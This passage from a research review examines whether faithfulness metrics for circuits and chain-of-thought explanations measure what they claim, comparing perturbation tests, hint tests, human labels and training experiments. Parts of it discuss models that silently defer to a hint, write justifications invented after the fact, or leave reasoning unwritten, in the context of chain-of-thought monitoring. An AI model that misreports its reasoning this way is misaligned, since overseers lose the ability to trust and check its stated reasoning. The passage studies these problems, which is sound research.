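| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
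| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

The score therefore misranked a minority of pairs, and under resampling the resulting losses were usually small. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, because with one answer per prompt and three resampled versions of each, a single changed answer moves the result by a third of a point. The errors under zeros are harder to dismiss because, for edited circuits on the task about years, the score misranked 53.4% of pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points.

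Some reversals also occur because the two measures assess different properties. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.55 and "John" 0.45. A circuit that gives them 0.49 and 0.51 has a KL divergence of only 0.007 but picks the wrong name. Another circuit that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 picks the right name but has a KL divergence of 1.39. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the measures can differ near such a boundary, where the preferred name changes.

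Using several metrics did not remove the problem. In addition to KL divergence, Geng and colleagues scored each circuit by the difference in logits and the difference in probabilities between right and wrong answers. For the circuits that the algorithms found in pretrained models, all three metrics ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, or about 8.5%. The loss was at least five points in 144 of these. KL divergence by itself ranked the worse circuit higher in about 29% of the same comparisons. But Geng and colleagues computed all three metrics from the same model runs with the same replacements, so the metrics are not independent checks.

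Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. Replacing signals outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it, so a circuit may score well because it is robust to the replacements. This is the argument about unfamiliar inputs applied to the inside of a model. To test this explanation, they restored some of the full model's original signals in 100 misranked pairs. For 96 pairs, they found a set of signals that, when restored, corrected the ranking on both the original and new prompts.

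That is good evidence that the replacements affect the ranking even when they come from real prompts, since 49 of the 50 pairs misranked under resampling were among the 96. But the search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, so running it on correctly ranked pairs too would help show whether restoring signals tends to correct errors or just changes rankings.

### Tests that alter the written reasoning

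An attribution has no effect on the output it describes, but a chain of thought can help to produce the answer. The model reads its own reasoning when it answers, so an evaluator can edit the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced four tests of this kind:

- **Early answering** cuts the reasoning short and asks for an answer.
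- **Adding mistakes** puts an error into one step and lets the model continue from there.
- **Paraphrasing** rewords the beginning and lets the model continue.
- **Filler tokens** replaces all the reasoning with dots.

In one example, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The original reasoning correctly concludes that 7.2% of the population have at least four. When the test changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not one of the options, and chose 4.67%, so the written reasoning clearly affected the answer.

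In most of these tests, a changed answer counts as evidence that the chain is faithful. Paraphrasing is the exception, because rewording a faithful chain should not change the answer. In the original filler test, Lanham and colleagues found that the dots alone did not improve accuracy. An improvement would have suggested that the model was doing useful work it didn't write down.

Two tests, early answering and adding mistakes, ranked Lanham and colleagues' eight sets of questions in almost the same order. The model's answers with and without the reasoning differed more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. On the easiest science questions, the model was right 96% of the time without writing any reasoning, so the reasoning was redundant.

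Steps within a chain can also be redundant. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) notes that if a model reasons by several routes, each enough to reach the answer, removing one step may not change the answer. The chain then appears to have no effect even though the model used it.

A model can also correct an error inserted into its reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes three responses to a corrupted step, using an example in which someone has 5 apples and buys 3 more. The evaluator changes the step to say that she buys 7, for a total of 12. The model may ignore the change and answer 8, correct the mistake and answer 8, or accept the change and answer 12. A test based only on the final answer can't distinguish the first two responses, although a model must read the step to correct it.

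### Different meanings of a faithful chain

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) separates three requirements for a faithful chain of thought. A chain is sufficient if it determines the answer, complete if it includes everything in the prompt that affected the answer, and necessary if changing it changes the answer. A chain can meet one requirement and fail another, so the view that metrics measure different properties also applies to explanations of language models.

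A common test of completeness adds a hint to the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B". If the model switches to B without mentioning the hint, the test labels its chain of thought unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that this test confuses an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. For some models, more than half of the flagged chains counted as faithful under other metrics. They also found that a hint can influence the answer through the written reasoning even when the reasoning never mentions it.

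Their distinction explains why the metrics disagree, but the omission can still do harm. An overseer who wants to know whether the model was deferring to a user needs to know about the hint, however much the model relied on the rest of its reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends continuing to use chains of thought for monitoring, but not treating them as sufficient explanations without further verification.

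Researchers also have to choose who or what judges the text. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compared two automatic classifiers on 12 models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first with one, at 98.9% faithful, and seventh with the other, at 68.3%. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.67, with a confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.90. Attribution metrics don't have this source of disagreement because they don't require interpreting text.

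### A metric that scores faithful reasoning lower

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, compared several metrics with human judgements. The judgements came from Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, who had two experts label over 1,000 chains from four language models as faithful or unfaithful. One of the metrics removes each step in turn and averages the change in the probability of the answer:

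$$\text{step-removal score}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\big|P(a\mid C)-P(a\mid C^{\setminus i})\big|$$

Here $a$ is the model's answer, $C$ is the full chain with $T$ steps, and $C^{\setminus i}$ is the chain without step $i$. A higher score is supposed to mean a more faithful chain.

Angdembay and colleagues measured how well the score separated the two groups with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faithful chain scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one. Guessing gives 0.5. Across 633 chains from two models, the step-removal score achieved 0.349, so it usually ranked the unfaithful chain higher. The average scores were:

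| Answer | Labelled faithful | Labelled unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.230 | 0.405 |
| Incorrect | 0.371 | 0.397 |

The problem is concentrated among correct answers, where AUROC was 0.333. Among incorrect answers it was 0.470, which is not clearly different from guessing.

Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that solved a problem scores low because it can often work out the answer again when a step is missing, while a model that wrote a justification for an answer it could not derive scores high because it may lose the answer. On this account, the metric measures how much the answer depends on the text.

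Angdembay and colleagues found the same reversal in a separate set of chains, from problems that a model first got wrong and then answered correctly after a hint that it never mentioned. The AUROC for separating these chains from those for problems the model had solved unaided was 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen. They caution that their explanation predicts this reversal, because the unaided chains all came from problems the model could already solve.

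If their explanation is right, the step-removal score correctly shows when a model can reach the answer without its written steps. An overseer may want to know this, because such a model could leave some of its reasoning unwritten. But the score is a poor guide to whether the reasoning is a justification invented afterwards, which is what many people would use it to find out.

### Changing what the model knows

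Evaluators can avoid human labels by giving a model a known reason for its answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, did this by editing facts in models. Suppose one model is edited to make Rihanna a researcher, and another to make her a lawyer. Asked whether she is a singer, both should answer no, but "she is a researcher" is a faithful explanation only for the first model. For that model, a good metric should score "she is a researcher" above "she is a lawyer."

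They wrote pairs of explanations like these for four tasks and measured how often each metric preferred the faithful one. This is the diagnosticity measure from the tests on attributions, with plausible but wrong explanations in place of random numbers. The results for two of the tasks were as follows, where 0.5 is the baseline:

| Metric | Fact-checking, Qwen | Fact-checking, Gemma | Multi-step reasoning, Qwen | Multi-step reasoning, Gemma |
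|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.490 | 0.465 |
| Filler tokens | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.515 | 0.470 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.440 | 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.510 | 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.490 | 0.540 |

CC-SHAP uses Shapley values to check whether the same input words matter for the explanation and the answer. No metric beat the baseline on every task with both models, and none clearly beat it on multi-step reasoning. Paraphrasing was the most dependable, significantly beating the baseline in five of eight cases.

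Filler tokens and early answering did well with Qwen and badly with Gemma on the same fact-checking task. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that unfamiliar inputs may partly explain the difference, because a truncated explanation can end mid-sentence and some models may handle that worse than others. Paraphrasing avoids this problem by keeping the text fluent.

Diagnosticity also depends on whether the score is binary or continuous. With Qwen on fact-checking, the filler-tokens metric's diagnosticity fell from 0.824 to 0.008 when it recorded only whether the answer changed, instead of how much the answer's probability changed. A binary score usually produces ties, which count as failures here too.

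This test depends on the edits working. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava edited a model by stating the new fact in its prompt. They checked whether the model then predicted the text of the faithful explanation better than that of the unfaithful one. It nearly always did on fact-checking, but less than half the time on an analogy task. CC-SHAP's best result, 0.939 with Gemma, came from the analogy task, so it is hard to interpret.

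Other researchers have also built chains with known answers. *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* (Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, 2026), cited by Angdembay and colleagues, reports AUROCs below 0.5 for perturbation metrics on constructed cases, so the human labels are not the only evidence that these metrics can rank explanations the wrong way round.

### Whether training on one metric improves the others

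If the metrics measured the same property, training a model to score better on one should also raise its scores on the others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, using three models and two sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, they sampled several chains of thought, scored them with one metric and trained the model to write chains like the best one. In half of the training runs, they also trained it to avoid chains like the worst one. They then measured the trained model with the other metrics.

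Training a model on one of Lanham and colleagues' four tests improved its result on another in 45 of 72 cases on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. Both counts exceed the 36 expected if improvements and declines were equally likely, but they are well short of 72. Training on the test that adds mistakes to the model's reasoning worsened the paraphrasing result in eight of 12 cases. A model should change its answer after a mistake is added but not after a change of wording, so one that becomes more sensitive to any change in its reasoning may improve on one test and get worse on the other.

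Merging trained models produced the same conflict. Sun and colleagues merged a Llama model trained on early answering with one trained on filler tokens. The early-answering score rose from 0.12 to 0.38 and the filler score from 0.15 to 0.38, but the paraphrasing score, for which zero is best, worsened from −0.02 to −0.04.

Sun and colleagues also used a metric that involves altering the model instead of the text. They made the model unlearn the knowledge in one step of the chain and checked whether its answer changed. Training on this metric improved scores on the text-based metrics in 24 of 30 cases on science questions and 23 of 25 on logic questions. This suggests that the metrics have something in common, but Sun and colleagues don't claim that any of them is valid. The training may have made the models depend more on what they write.

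The experiment has no close parallel for ordinary feature attributions, because optimising an attribution changes only the explanation unless a developer also retrains the model. Training a model to write better chains of reasoning can change how it reaches its answers. That could be useful if the model comes to reason in ways people can check, but a higher score after training doesn't mean that the metric described the original model well.

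### Human labels and reference circuits as answer keys

Human labels are a weak ground truth for what happens inside a model. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that annotators can't observe a model's internal reasoning, so their annotators looked for visible signs such as skipped steps and selective explanations. These signs can reveal bad reasoning, but a fluent justification may contain none of them. Angdembay and colleagues show a reasoning chain that reads like a genuine solution even though a hint produced it. Labels like these therefore come closer to measuring plausibility than faithfulness.

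The two annotators agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 81 to 97 out of 100, but this was measured after they had discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they could not resolve. The labels also overlap with answer correctness. Angdembay and colleagues found that 69% of the unfaithful chains in the released data had wrong answers, while the counts in Shen and colleagues' paper give 52%. Predicting unfaithfulness only from whether the answer was wrong gave an AUROC of 0.696, better than any metric except a language model judging the chain, which reached 0.782 on the full set. The judge may have done well partly because it had access to the same visible signs as the annotators.

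Sun and colleagues rejected human evaluation altogether for this reason. That seems too strict for an overseer who wants to catch visibly bad reasoning. The labels are a reasonable target for that task, but they are much less suitable for deciding whether a convincing chain of reasoning describes what the model did.

The hint experiment gets its labels from the model's behaviour rather than an annotator's impression. But a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. When Angdembay and colleagues asked the same questions again without the hint, the models solved 59% of those they had first got wrong, so the hint may not have caused every changed answer.

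The reliability of a reference circuit depends on how researchers obtained it. In Geng and colleagues' small models with known mechanisms, the reference circuits gave the full model's answer at least 97% of the time. The published GPT-2 circuit for choosing the right name did so 99% of the time. But the published circuit for completing Python documentation agreed with its model only 34% of the time, and three of the four search algorithms found circuits that did better on average. A metric that ranked one of those circuits above the reference would not necessarily be wrong.

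Geng and colleagues avoid this problem by judging every circuit, including the reference, on how well it reproduces the model's answers. But their test uses resampling, so it relies on the assumptions of that method. They also point out that a circuit can give the right answers through a different mechanism from the model's. Their results can show that the circuit a score ranked higher reproduced the model's answers less well, but not which of the two circuits was closer to the real mechanism.
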